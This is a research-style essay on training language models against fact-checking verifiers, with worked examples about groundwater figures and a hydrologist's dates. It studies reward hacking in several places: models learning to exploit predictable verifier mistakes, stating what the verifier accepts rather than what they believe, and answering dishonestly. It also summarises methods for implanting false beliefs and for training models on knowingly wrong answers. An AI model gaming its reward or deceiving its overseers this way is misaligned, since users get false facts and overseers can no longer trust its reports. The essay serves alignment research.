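The threshold describes the best policy, and a model may fail to learn it. Part of the difficulty lies in GRPO. Suppose that out of eight attempts at a question, six decline to answer and two are wrong. The rewards are six zeros and two values of −c. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, each refusal has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong answer about −1.73, whether c is 1 or 9. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that this happens in every group with only two different rewards. Only groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal preserve the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare in the training they examined. They think this explains why an earlier attempt to train one model for many different penalties had no visible effect.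 (Cai and colleagues found that the same step can cancel their corrected verdicts, so they use the corrected values without normalising them.)

He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, limited the size of the largest penalties late in training, and put the required confidence in each prompt. As they raised the required confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with four billion parameters went from declining about 19 percent of questions to about 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. The model had learned to be more careful when mistakes carried larger penalties, but its accuracy at the highest setting was well below the required 90 percent, so it was still overconfident.

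Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with much the same payoffs. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, and none of their changes to the reinforcement learning brought a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions and 252 updates, so this is weak evidence that the method can't work. They also left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge which of its answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the judge raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the judge still scored worse than a system that never answers.

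Terven and colleagues point out that the payoffs give a model a reason to act on its probability of being right but don't ensure that it knows this probability. Training can evidently improve the model's estimate on familiar kinds of questions, but it is less clear that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar ones.

### When honest answers are true answers

So far the model has been unsure of its facts, but Friedl and colleagues consider agents with little uncertainty. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that if an agent is capable enough and in a position to guess the value of some quantity Y correctly, its best guess will always be true. Its honest answers about Y are then exactly its truthful ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty.

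An agent is in a position to guess correctly only if, for everything it might observe, a single value of Y is the most likely and that value is the true one with probability 1. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the agent's observations completely determining Y, so even a referee with nearly infallible linesmen doesn't qualify.

Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A capable agent has low regret even when its environment changes. They imagine an AI that reports the weather from a station's instruments and learns that the wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If someone checks its answers against another station, a capable agent will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the remaining measurements and usual conditions.

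The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent can keep its regret low under all such changes only if it has an accurate model of what causes what in its environment. The errors in its probabilities shrink at least in proportion to its regret, δ. Friedl and colleagues use this to bound the error in the probability that the agent gives to the true value of Y after making its observations. In the real environment this probability is 1, so the agent's must be at least 1 − kδ for some constant k. When kδ is below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is correct.

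The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. Suppose that Marent gave up her post in 1983 but advised the water board until 1988. A developer who thinks of retirement as a single event asks when she retired, and the agent has two dates and no variable called "retirement". Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside.
- The agent makes no mistakes about what it observes.
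- The agent's answer doesn't change the facts on which its reward depends. A prediction of a bank run that starts the bank run would break this condition.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise an agent could do well without learning how the environment works.

Even then the theorem covers almost all environments of this kind, with some exceptions.

Something like these conditions may hold for facts that appear many times in a model's training data, and they should hold for more facts as models improve. They may not hold for facts the model has only partly learned, such as a date in the life of a minor hydrologist. The theorem equates honest policies with truthful ones, but it doesn't predict that capable agents will follow them, so it is compatible with the MASK finding that larger models were not more honest. Friedl and colleagues also warn that an agent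 trained with correct feedback on some questions may still answer others dishonestly.

### Where real verifiers fall short

The favourable case needs questions that the verifier can settle, a suitable penalty, and mistakes that don't depend on the claim.

Whether the verifier can settle a question depends on the subject. Code tests and quiz answer keys do so most reliably, although tests can miss bugs and answer keys can omit valid alternatives. Verifiers that search the web do worse, because the results often leave part of a claim unresolved. If no document mentions a fact, s is close to zero, even when the model is confident and correct. For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues would allow statements with suitable caveats and object only to overconfident ones.

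Each of the two factuality rewards implies a threshold for adding a claim, though neither has an explicit penalty c. Under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, leaving aside the bonus for helpfulness, an answer with F supported claims out of T scores F/(T + 1). Adding a claim with acceptance probability a brings the expected score to (F + a)/(T + 2), which is an improvement when a > F/(T + 1). The threshold is therefore the answer's score so far. A claim with a 60 percent chance of passing raises the expected reward if the answer scores 0.5 but lowers it if the answer scores 0.9, even if the model's confidence in the claim is the same. Under the formula of Tong Chen and colleagues, an answer without contradictions already earns the full reward of 1. A further claim can't raise it and might reduce it to 0, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from leaving the claim out. Neither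 threshold corresponds to a confidence level that somebody chose to suit readers.

The hardest condition to meet is that the verifier's mistakes don't depend on the claim. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers can violate it, and treat s and f as averages. Their corrections still helped in tests where the mistakes followed more complicated patterns. But they also cite studies where the pattern is obvious. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38 percent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. These checkers often reject correct answers in an unusual format, such as 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. Language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35 and 66.8 percent of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model can learn to write that phrase whether or not it believes the answer that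 follows.

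## When paying for accepted claims pays for agreeing with the verifier

If a verifier's mistakes are random, the claim a model believes most is still the one most likely to pass. Mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse this order. The argument that a verifier reward teaches conformity has four steps:

1. Claim verifiers make mistakes.
2. A model can predict some of these mistakes from the question or the claim.
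3. Training makes a model more likely to write whatever earns more reward.
4. So where a model can predict a mistake, training teaches it to write what the verifier will accept, even if it believes something else.

No existing verifier is free of mistakes. The open questions are how many of them a model could predict and whether training finds them.

### A figure that has changed

Suppose an old survey estimated the groundwater under Graz at 40 million cubic metres, and a recent survey with better instruments found 55 million. A model has read both reports and gives the new figure a credence of 0.9 and the old one 0.1. Most web pages still repeat the old figure. On questions like this, the verifier accepts the new figure with probability 0.2 and the old one with probability 0.85.

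Here the old figure is more likely to pass than the revised one. If the verifier's mistakes didn't depend on the claim, the acceptance formula with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would give the revised figure a 0.82 chance of passing and the old one 0.18. The next table gives the expected reward when an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected one loses c points.

| Penalty c | State the revised figure | State the old figure | Say nothing |
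|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | −7.00 | −0.50 | 0 |

Giving the old figure earns 0.65(1 + c) points more than giving the revised one, so raising the penalty c widens the gap. Once c exceeds about 5.7, the model does better to say nothing than to agree with the verifier, but no penalty makes the honest answer the best option.

The two factuality rewards have the same problem, because both give the old figure a higher expected reward than the revised one. If the rest of the answer contains nine claims, eight of them supported, the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, without the helpfulness bonus, gives an expected score of 0.745 with the revised figure, 0.805 with the old one and 0.800 if the answer includes neither. Under the all-or-nothing reward of Tong Chen and colleagues, switching from the revised figure to the old one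 raises the chance of the full reward from 0.2 to 0.85, if nothing else in the answer conflicts with the documents.

A test of the verifier's overall accuracy could easily miss this. Suppose revised figures make up 5 percent of the training questions, and the verifier has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on all the others. If the newer figure is right nine times out of ten, the verifier accepts the true figure on these questions only 26.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.85) and the false one 78.5 percent of the time. Over all the questions, s is still 0.87 and f is 0.13. A model that can't tell revised figures from other claims therefore still earns the most reward by being honest. A model that can tell them apart earns more with a separate policy for them, because s − f is −0.52 on those questions. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, wrong answers take over when s − f is negative.

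### What the theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. In their model, an evaluator forms a best guess about a quantity Y from what it can observe. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches this guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator. This concept generalises what Christiano, Cotra and Xu earlier called the human simulator, an AI that answers as its human overseers would.

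Let E be the answer the evaluator will judge correct. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake about Y if, for some distribution of situations in training,

the most probable value of E, given what the agent observes ≠ the most probable value of Y, given what the agent observes

Both probabilities come from an accurate model of the environment, which includes the evaluator. In the Graz example, the most probable value is 40 million for E and 55 million for Y. If the evaluator is infallible, E and Y are always the same, so it makes no mistakes that a model could learn. An evaluator that errs at random may not make learnable mistakes either.

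Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. This is because a robustly capable agent does whatever earns the most reward, and giving the most probable value of E earns the most. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such an agent also has an accurate model of its environment, so its best guess about Y is the most probable value of Y. When the two values differ, the agent answers with the most probable value of E instead of its best guess about Y.

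A "robustly capable" agent must follow the best possible policy under every distribution it might face, not just do well on average. In the example with 5 percent revised figures, an honest agent loses 0.65 of expected reward on each revised figure and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is only about 0.03. Most developers would be happy with an agent that close to the maximum. But the theorem doesn't apply to it, because it would lose the full 0.65 on a set of questions consisting only of revised figures.

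The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Friedl and colleagues call a policy honest only if every answer is honest, so the best policy counts as dishonest if the evaluator makes even one predictable mistake. Where the evaluator makes no predictable mistakes, the evaluation simulator and an honest agent give the same answers. The agent in the theorem also must name a value, while a model writing a biography can leave the figure out.

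The theorem assumes that the evaluator understands the world correctly and errs only because it can't observe everything. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. Real verifiers also misread evidence and bring their own opinions to it.

### Mistakes a model could predict

Many of a verifier's mistakes come from the documents it retrieves. Pages go out of date, so a verifier is likely to reject recent revisions of population figures, death tolls and scientific estimates. Pages also copy one another's errors, such as the misprint that gives 1955 for Marent's move to the water board. A language model is well placed to predict both kinds of mistake because it learned from a large amount of web text and has some idea of what a typical page on a subject contains.

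A verifier can also judge a claim by what its language model learned in training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much verifiers do this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They gave each verifier a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. A verifier that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The table gives results for claims about Wikipedia facts. The last two columns show the percentage of its original accuracy that each verifier kept, so 100 would mean that the deletions did not change its accuracy.

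| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence (%) | Accuracy kept after one deletion (%) | Accuracy kept after four deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 45 | 22 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81 | 25 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83 | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 56 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with and without evidence | 96 | 1 | 0 |

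The figures after one deletion probably overstate the problem, because another sentence may still have supported the claim. That is less likely after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama still gave many of their original verdicts. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims and their evidence made Llama more accurate but far less dependent on the evidence. Deng and colleagues fixed this by adding training examples with the evidence removed and "not enough information" as the right answer. The original models also relied much less on memory for scientific claims, where GPT-4o-mini kept only 1 percent of its accuracy after four deletions.

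The experiment shows that some verifiers fill gaps in the evidence with what they have memorized. It doesn't show them overruling evidence that conflicts with what they memorized, or making mistakes, since the verdicts that stayed the same after the deletions were correct. If the search results don't mention the groundwater under Graz, a verifier might accept the figure of 40 million because it memorized it, when it should return "no evidence". Language models learn from much the same text, so a model in training could predict fairly well what its verifier has memorized.

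However, the text that makes a model good at predicting the verifier also shapes what the model believes. If nearly every page gives 40 million, the model may well believe that figure. Its answer is then wrong, but honest and accepted. Honesty and reward conflict only if the model gives more weight to a few good sources than to many poor ones. Weak models may rarely do this. If stronger models are better at judging sources, they will disagree with the majority of pages more often, and the conflict will become more common.

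### Whether training finds the pattern

An experiment on ordinary language-model training, without a verifier, suggests that models treat patterned errors differently from random ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule. He then divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent.

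With random errors in its training data, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the time. With the consistent false rule, it did so 49 percent of the time, so it had no preference for the truth. Krestnikov also varied how he chose the wrong answers in the training data for larger models, which had 418 million to 3 billion parameters. When the choice was unpredictable, these models gave the correct solution 54 to 57 percent of the time. When the choice depended on one visible digit, so that a model could learn it, they did so only 43 to 45 percent of the time.

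These results fit the idea that random mistakes partly cancel out while patterned ones don't, but they are weak evidence about verifier rewards. In the test with the visible digit, the correct solution still had a higher probability than the wrong answer the pattern selected, and Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had just become less confident in the correct one. The models did prefer the truth to one false rule, which was built differently from the others. Krestnikov also withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after finding that his original measure exaggerated the models' preference for correct answers.

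In the same experiments, when solutions following a consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, rising to 90 percent at 80 to 20. This effect of repetition supports the worry that a model will often share the errors that most pages repeat.

Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions a particular side effect". A language model acting as verifier decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models then judged the same answers by the same rubrics. The panel's judgments did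 not affect training, so the researchers could see which criteria the verifier had credited but the panel rejected.

The researchers compared two verifiers. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a three-member panel on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected.

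| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits the whole panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92 | Between 15 and 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92 | Between 19 and 28, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score for the same answers improved much less and then levelled off. By the end, the panel judged most of the credit the model had gained to be undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found about the same increase, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

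The percentages could have risen even if the model learned nothing about the verifier's mistakes. A model probably earns the easy, deserved credits early, so undeserved ones would make up a growing share of the rest. But that doesn't explain why the total reward kept rising after the panel's score had stopped. The medical runs also had different results on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gain.

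The verifiers' mistakes also followed patterns. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 undeserved credits. In about a third, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The mix of mistakes was much the same for both verifiers and throughout training, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other. Answers that touch on every topic without being precise about any would exploit both kinds of mistake, and the trained models' answers did become much longer.

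Better verification also had limits. When the panel judged the GPT-OSS-120B medical run without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent of the questions, partly because the trained model made more factual errors. The rubrics were at fault because they put about 90 percent of their weight on what an answer should contain and very little on what it should avoid.

The study is good evidence that a model can learn through training to exploit a verifier's predictable mistakes, and that a stronger verifier reduces the problem considerably. It doesn't show conformity in the full sense, because the researchers didn't test whether the model believed what it wrote. The panel is also only a proxy for the truth, and GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members when judged against human experts. The verifiers worked without retrieved documents, so a better judge of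 rubrics might still reject the revised figure for Graz if most of its search results gave the old one.

### Whether training looks for the most reward

Some critics accept that agreeing with the verifier would earn more reward but doubt that a model would learn to do it. They point out that training strengthens whatever computations produced the answers that scored well, rather than comparing all possible policies and picking the one with the most reward. If a model already tends to state what it believes, doing so will usually score well, and training will strengthen the connection between its beliefs and its answers. On this view, a reward that is usually right could produce an honest model, and occasional wrong verdicts wouldn't be enough to teach it to imitate the verifier.

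One version of the objection concerns PPO, an older training method that uses a second network to estimate future reward. When rewards are rare, most updates depend on these estimates, so the reward affects the model only indirectly. This version applies less to the two factuality recipes because they use GRPO, which compares the rewards within each group directly.

The general objection is stronger, and the Graz example shows when it holds. Suppose the model gives answers in proportion to its credence in them, so it writes the old figure one time in ten. A group of eight answers then has a 57 percent chance of including the old figure at least once. If it appears once and is the only answer the verifier accepts, its advantage is +0.875 and that of each of the other seven is −0.125. Training then makes the old figure more common in later groups. This can happen without the model trying to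 work out what the verifier accepts, because its own uncertainty leads it to write the old figure occasionally and the reward reinforces that answer.

Suppose the model has a firm habit of giving its best guess and writes the old figure only once in a thousand answers. A typical run by Tong Chen and colleagues has 32,000 groups. If 5 percent of them concern revised figures, only about 13 groups will contain the old figure even once. The reward for conformity is as large as before, but the model hardly ever conforms, so its initial habit of honesty gives it some protection and it may well stay honest.

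The critics are also right that the reward doesn't determine what the model learns from such groups. It might learn to predict the verifier, or to give whichever figure appears most often in print. When a figure has been revised, both habits produce the old figure. (Training might also change what the model believes, which is a separate question.) Still, the models in the rubric study learned to exploit their verifier through ordinary training, so reinforcing habits is sometimes enough to teach a model to do so.

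### Whether the KL penalty holds the model back

A designer might hope that the penalty for drifting from the starting model will keep it honest. How well this works depends on the size of β, the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes the answer y, and R(y) the expected reward for that answer. The best policy is then

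π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The starting model's probabilities survive, but each is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For two answers that differ only in the figure they give for Graz, the odds are

π*(old)/π*(revised) = π₀(old)/π₀(revised) × exp(reward gap/β)

Under the formula of Xilun Chen and colleagues, switching to the old figure raises the expected score by 0.65/11, or about 0.059, in an answer with 10 claims, but by only 0.01 in an answer with 64. With β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of writing the old figure by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The next table shows how often the best policy would write the old figure if the starting model does so 10 percent of the time.

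| β | Reward gap of 0.01 (%) | Reward gap of 0.059 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 98 |
| 0.001 | 99.96 | Almost 100 |

A penalty with β = 0.1 leaves the model close to where it started in both cases. With β = 0.001, the penalty makes almost no difference. Increasing the old figure's share from 10 percent to nearly 100 adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to the KL divergence, which raises the penalty by about 0.0023. The same change raises the reward by about 0.009 even in the long answer.

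Other papers also describe limits to the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty's weight β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as only opposing the pressure from the reward, so designers have to tune it carefully. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. That problem shouldn't arise when the reward is the share of supported claims, which always lies between 0 and 1.

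*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the best policy gives every answer some probability as long as the starting model does, so the honest answer never disappears completely. But with a gap of 0.01 and β = 0.001, it would appear about four times in 10,000 answers, which is too rare to be useful to a reader.

A better reason for optimism is that real training runs stop well short of the best policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a policy's reward minus penalty falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the best policy. When β is small, a model can be very far from the best policy and score almost as well. In the long answer with β = 0.001, a model that training leaves unchanged, still writing the revised figure 90 percent of the time, falls short by only 0.0067. A training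 run could therefore come within 0.01 of the maximum without making the model any less honest about Graz.

A gap this small is also hard to detect among the other differences between answers. Suppose these differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model writes the old figure 10 percent of the time. The average gap of 0.01 would then reach twice its standard error only after about 4,400 answers. No training run includes that many answers about the groundwater under Graz. But if the model can recognise revised figures as a group, it can learn from all of them together, and 4,400 answers is less than 2 percent of a run with 256,000.

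In the rubric study, the penalty, with β set to 0.01, didn't stop the model from exploiting GPT-4o-mini. Standard GRPO may have weakened the penalty further, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences in reward. Xilun Chen and colleagues left out that step, so their model should be less sensitive to those differences.

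## Whether training changes the belief or only the statement

Suppose that before training, a model firmly and correctly believed that Ilse Marent joined the Graz water board in 1952. After training against a verifier that accepts only 1955, it writes 1955. Training may have changed its belief to 1955, or it may still believe 1952 and write 1955 because that earns more reward. Readers get the same wrong year in both cases, but the model is sincerely mistaken if its belief changed and dishonest if it didn't.

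If the model still holds its old belief, a better question or a probe might recover the right year, but if training has replaced that belief, the model has lost a fact it used to know. Yet a training run judged only by honesty tests such as MASK looks better the more thoroughly it overwrites the model's correct beliefs.

### When a model should defer to the verifier

Changing a belief after a contradiction can be perfectly reasonable. A model that wrongly believes Marent studied in Vienna should accept a correction from the university's records in Zurich. How far a rejection should move it depends on how often the verifier rejects true claims compared with false ones. For a verifier that accepts true claims with probability s and false claims with probability f, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

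credence after a rejection = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a model that started with a credence of 0.9 should drop to 0.5 after a rejection, because the claim is as likely to be true and wrongly rejected as false and rightly rejected. A model that started at 0.7 should drop to 0.21, while one that started at 0.99 should drop only to 0.92. So even a confident model should lower its credence when a good verifier rejects its claim, but it can sometimes still reasonably believe the claim.

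For the revised Graz groundwater figure, by contrast, the verifier's verdict depends on which figure most web pages repeat. It accepts 55 million cubic metres with probability 0.2 whether or not that figure is correct, so a rejection is no evidence against it. A model with a well-founded credence of 0.9 in the figure should therefore stay at 0.9 after a rejection instead of deferring to the verifier.

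It also matters whether the verifier has information that the model lacks. If the new survey came out after the model's training data ended, the model still believes the old figure and should defer to a search engine that finds the new one. But if the model has already learned from the same web pages, and gave them little weight because it had also learned from the survey, a verifier that retrieves those pages again adds nothing new, and finding ten of them is hardly better evidence than finding one if they all copy the same misprint.

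### Why a reward is not evidence

In the two factuality recipes, the verifier gets the documents, and the model gets neither the documents nor the verdict, only a reward. If the search results were in its prompt, the model could detect that every page giving 1955 has the same wording and probably the same origin, which it can't do from the reward alone.

Responding to evidence and training with GRPO also stop at different points. Suppose the evidence justifies a credence of 0.5 in each year. A model that responded to the evidence would settle there. Under GRPO, each group of answers that contains both years pushes the model further towards 1955, even though the documents are the same and provide no new evidence. Apart from the KL penalty, the push ends only when every answer in the group gives 1955.

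Evidence changes what a sincere speaker says by changing what she believes. A reward acts directly on a model's statements and may or may not change its beliefs.

A reward could change a language model's beliefs, because everything the model knows came from adjusting its weights to make some text more probable, and a reward adjusts the same weights. If a model has to write 1955 in every context, replacing the stored year might be the simplest solution. If the training questions cover thousands of people with misprinted dates, a general habit of giving the most commonly printed date would earn the same reward without replacing each date separately. The mathematics of the reward doesn't determine which of these happens, so only experiments can settle the question.

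Experiments with evidence in the prompt show that how often a model has seen a claim in training does not reliably predict whether it will hold on to that claim when the evidence contradicts it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a study in which researchers changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to conflict with familiar physics, and language models kept acting on the familiar rules. Earlier work suggested that models would hold on more strongly to rules they had met often in training, but in the paper's own setting they gave up those rules more readily.

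### A test before and after training

The direct way to separate the two outcomes is to measure beliefs before and after training on claims where the verifier is wrong. A study could proceed as follows:

1. Collect claims that an authoritative source confirms, that the verifier rejects, and that the model affirms consistently and with high probability across neutral questions.
2. Train one copy of the model with the verifier as it is, and another with the verdicts on these claims corrected. Any difference between the copies then comes from the wrong verdicts and not from training in general.
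3. Compare what each copy writes, the probabilities behind its answers and the readings of probes with the same measurements before training.

Some of the questions should be about consequences of the claim, because a model that had only learned to write a date might not have adjusted its answers to those. The next table shows what to expect for Marent, who was born in 1921.

| Measurement after training | If the model believes 1955 | If it only writes 1955 |
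|---|---|---|
| Year in a biography | 1955 | 1955 |
| Her age when she joined the board | About 34 | About 31 |
| Probabilities in a multiple-choice question | Favour 1955 | Favour 1952 |
| Reply when a user objects to 1955 | Defends it | Returns to 1952 |
| Probe for truth | Marks 1955 as true | Marks 1952 as true |

A model that had learned to agree with the verifier everywhere would match the middle column on every question, and only the probe could detect this. Relying on the probe alone is risky because Cooney found that such detectors did much worse on models trained to state what they disbelieve. The test would give a clear result only if most rows supported the same conclusion.

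In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of models with an implanted belief about reward hacking, researchers ask a model to judge the answers they will train it on, sometimes presenting them as another model's work. The same question is worth asking here, because a model that writes 1955 without believing it might mark that year as an error in a biography presented as someone else's work.

Researchers would also need a way to summarise results over many claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its name from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards whether it is true, and measures this disregard before and after training on human preferences. Its index is

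BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's credence in each claim and whether it states that the claim is true (1) or false (0). An honest model that affirms whatever it believes and denies the rest has an r close to 1 and an index close to 0. However, a model that reliably stated the opposite of its beliefs would have an r close to −1, and its index would also be close to 0, because a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth. Complete conformity on wrongly rejected claims would look like this. For the test proposed here, the sign of r is therefore essential.

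Another approach changes what the model believes about the verifier. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains models on generated documents that describe a grader's preferences, then checks whether the models' behaviour changes. Researchers could teach one copy of the trained model that the verifier now uses the water board's annual reports, and another that it still uses popular web pages. If the model writes whatever the verifier accepts, only the copy that expects annual reports should return to 1952. If it believes 1955, both copies should write 1955. However, learning what the verifier accepts can also give the model a reason to change its belief about the year. The paper describes a similar problem, in which a model infers from the grader's preferences what other authorities want.

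No published study appears to have run the before-and-after test with a verifier that retrieves documents. The closest experiments implant false facts, fine-tune models on wrong answers, or use reinforcement learning with an exact checker.

### False facts that a model comes to believe

Training can change more than a model's statements. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three methods. The simplest was a prompt, the most persuasive of twenty. The second edited the weights in which the model stores a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary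 web texts.

To measure how deeply the model believed each fact, the researchers checked whether it used the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. The researchers then used probes to compare the model's internal representation of the fact with its representations of genuine knowledge.

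When prompted with the false fact, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged, and the probes could distinguish it from real knowledge. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Models trained on the documents usually kept the belief when challenged, and some defended it with invented details. For many of these facts, the representation measured by the probes was also much like that of real knowledge.

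The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model believed the law by one test but not by the other, so there may be no single answer to whether training changed its belief.

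A wrong year in the life of a minor hydrologist contradicts very little else that a model knows, so training on documents could probably implant it. Those documents would describe Marent joining the board in 1955, perhaps with an account of her appointment and first project. But a verifier reward only gives the model a higher score for stating that year, which might have a much shallower effect.

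### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied what happens when a model learns to give answers that it believes to be false. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given set of answers and involves no reward. They wanted to know whether false but harmless answers could cause emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas.

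The researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. A second model rated the results from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. For an arithmetic problem with the answer 108, one of the mildest mistakes gives 110 and one of the worst gives 240. The trivia answers range from placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid to having it float in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and asked each copy unrelated questions.

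The share of misaligned answers to those unrelated questions was 4 percent after training on the mildest arithmetic mistakes and more than 60 percent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another. The models' general abilities stayed mostly intact, so damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

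Measurements of the models' beliefs after training gave conflicting results. When the models answered freely, they gave wrong answers about as severe as those in their training data. When they chose between six options, they still gave the true answer the highest probability, which might suggest that their beliefs had survived. But a probe was less able to tell the trained falsehoods from the truth, a possible sign that the beliefs were changing. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suspect that it causes the misalignment. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on free answers had little effect on how the models answered multiple-choice questions, in which case their preference for the truth would partly reflect the type of question.

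A second experiment is closer to the case of Marent, because it changed a single fact. The researchers started with twenty facts and kept twelve for which a probe showed that the model already represented the truth. One was the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum. For each fact, they produced two sets of false answers to the same questions. In the instructed version, a prompt told the model to answer as if a false claim were true, for example that Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that it was false. In the immersive version, the prompt described a world where Remain had won and what followed from that, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers removed the prompts before fine-tuning, so the trained models saw only the questions and answers.

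All the models learned to state the false fact. To estimate how much of the old belief survived, the researchers took the probe's average score for true statements about the fact, subtracted its average score for the false ones, and scaled the difference so that they could compare facts. In the instructed version, models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. (The figure of 0.96 seems to leave out the fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicts.)

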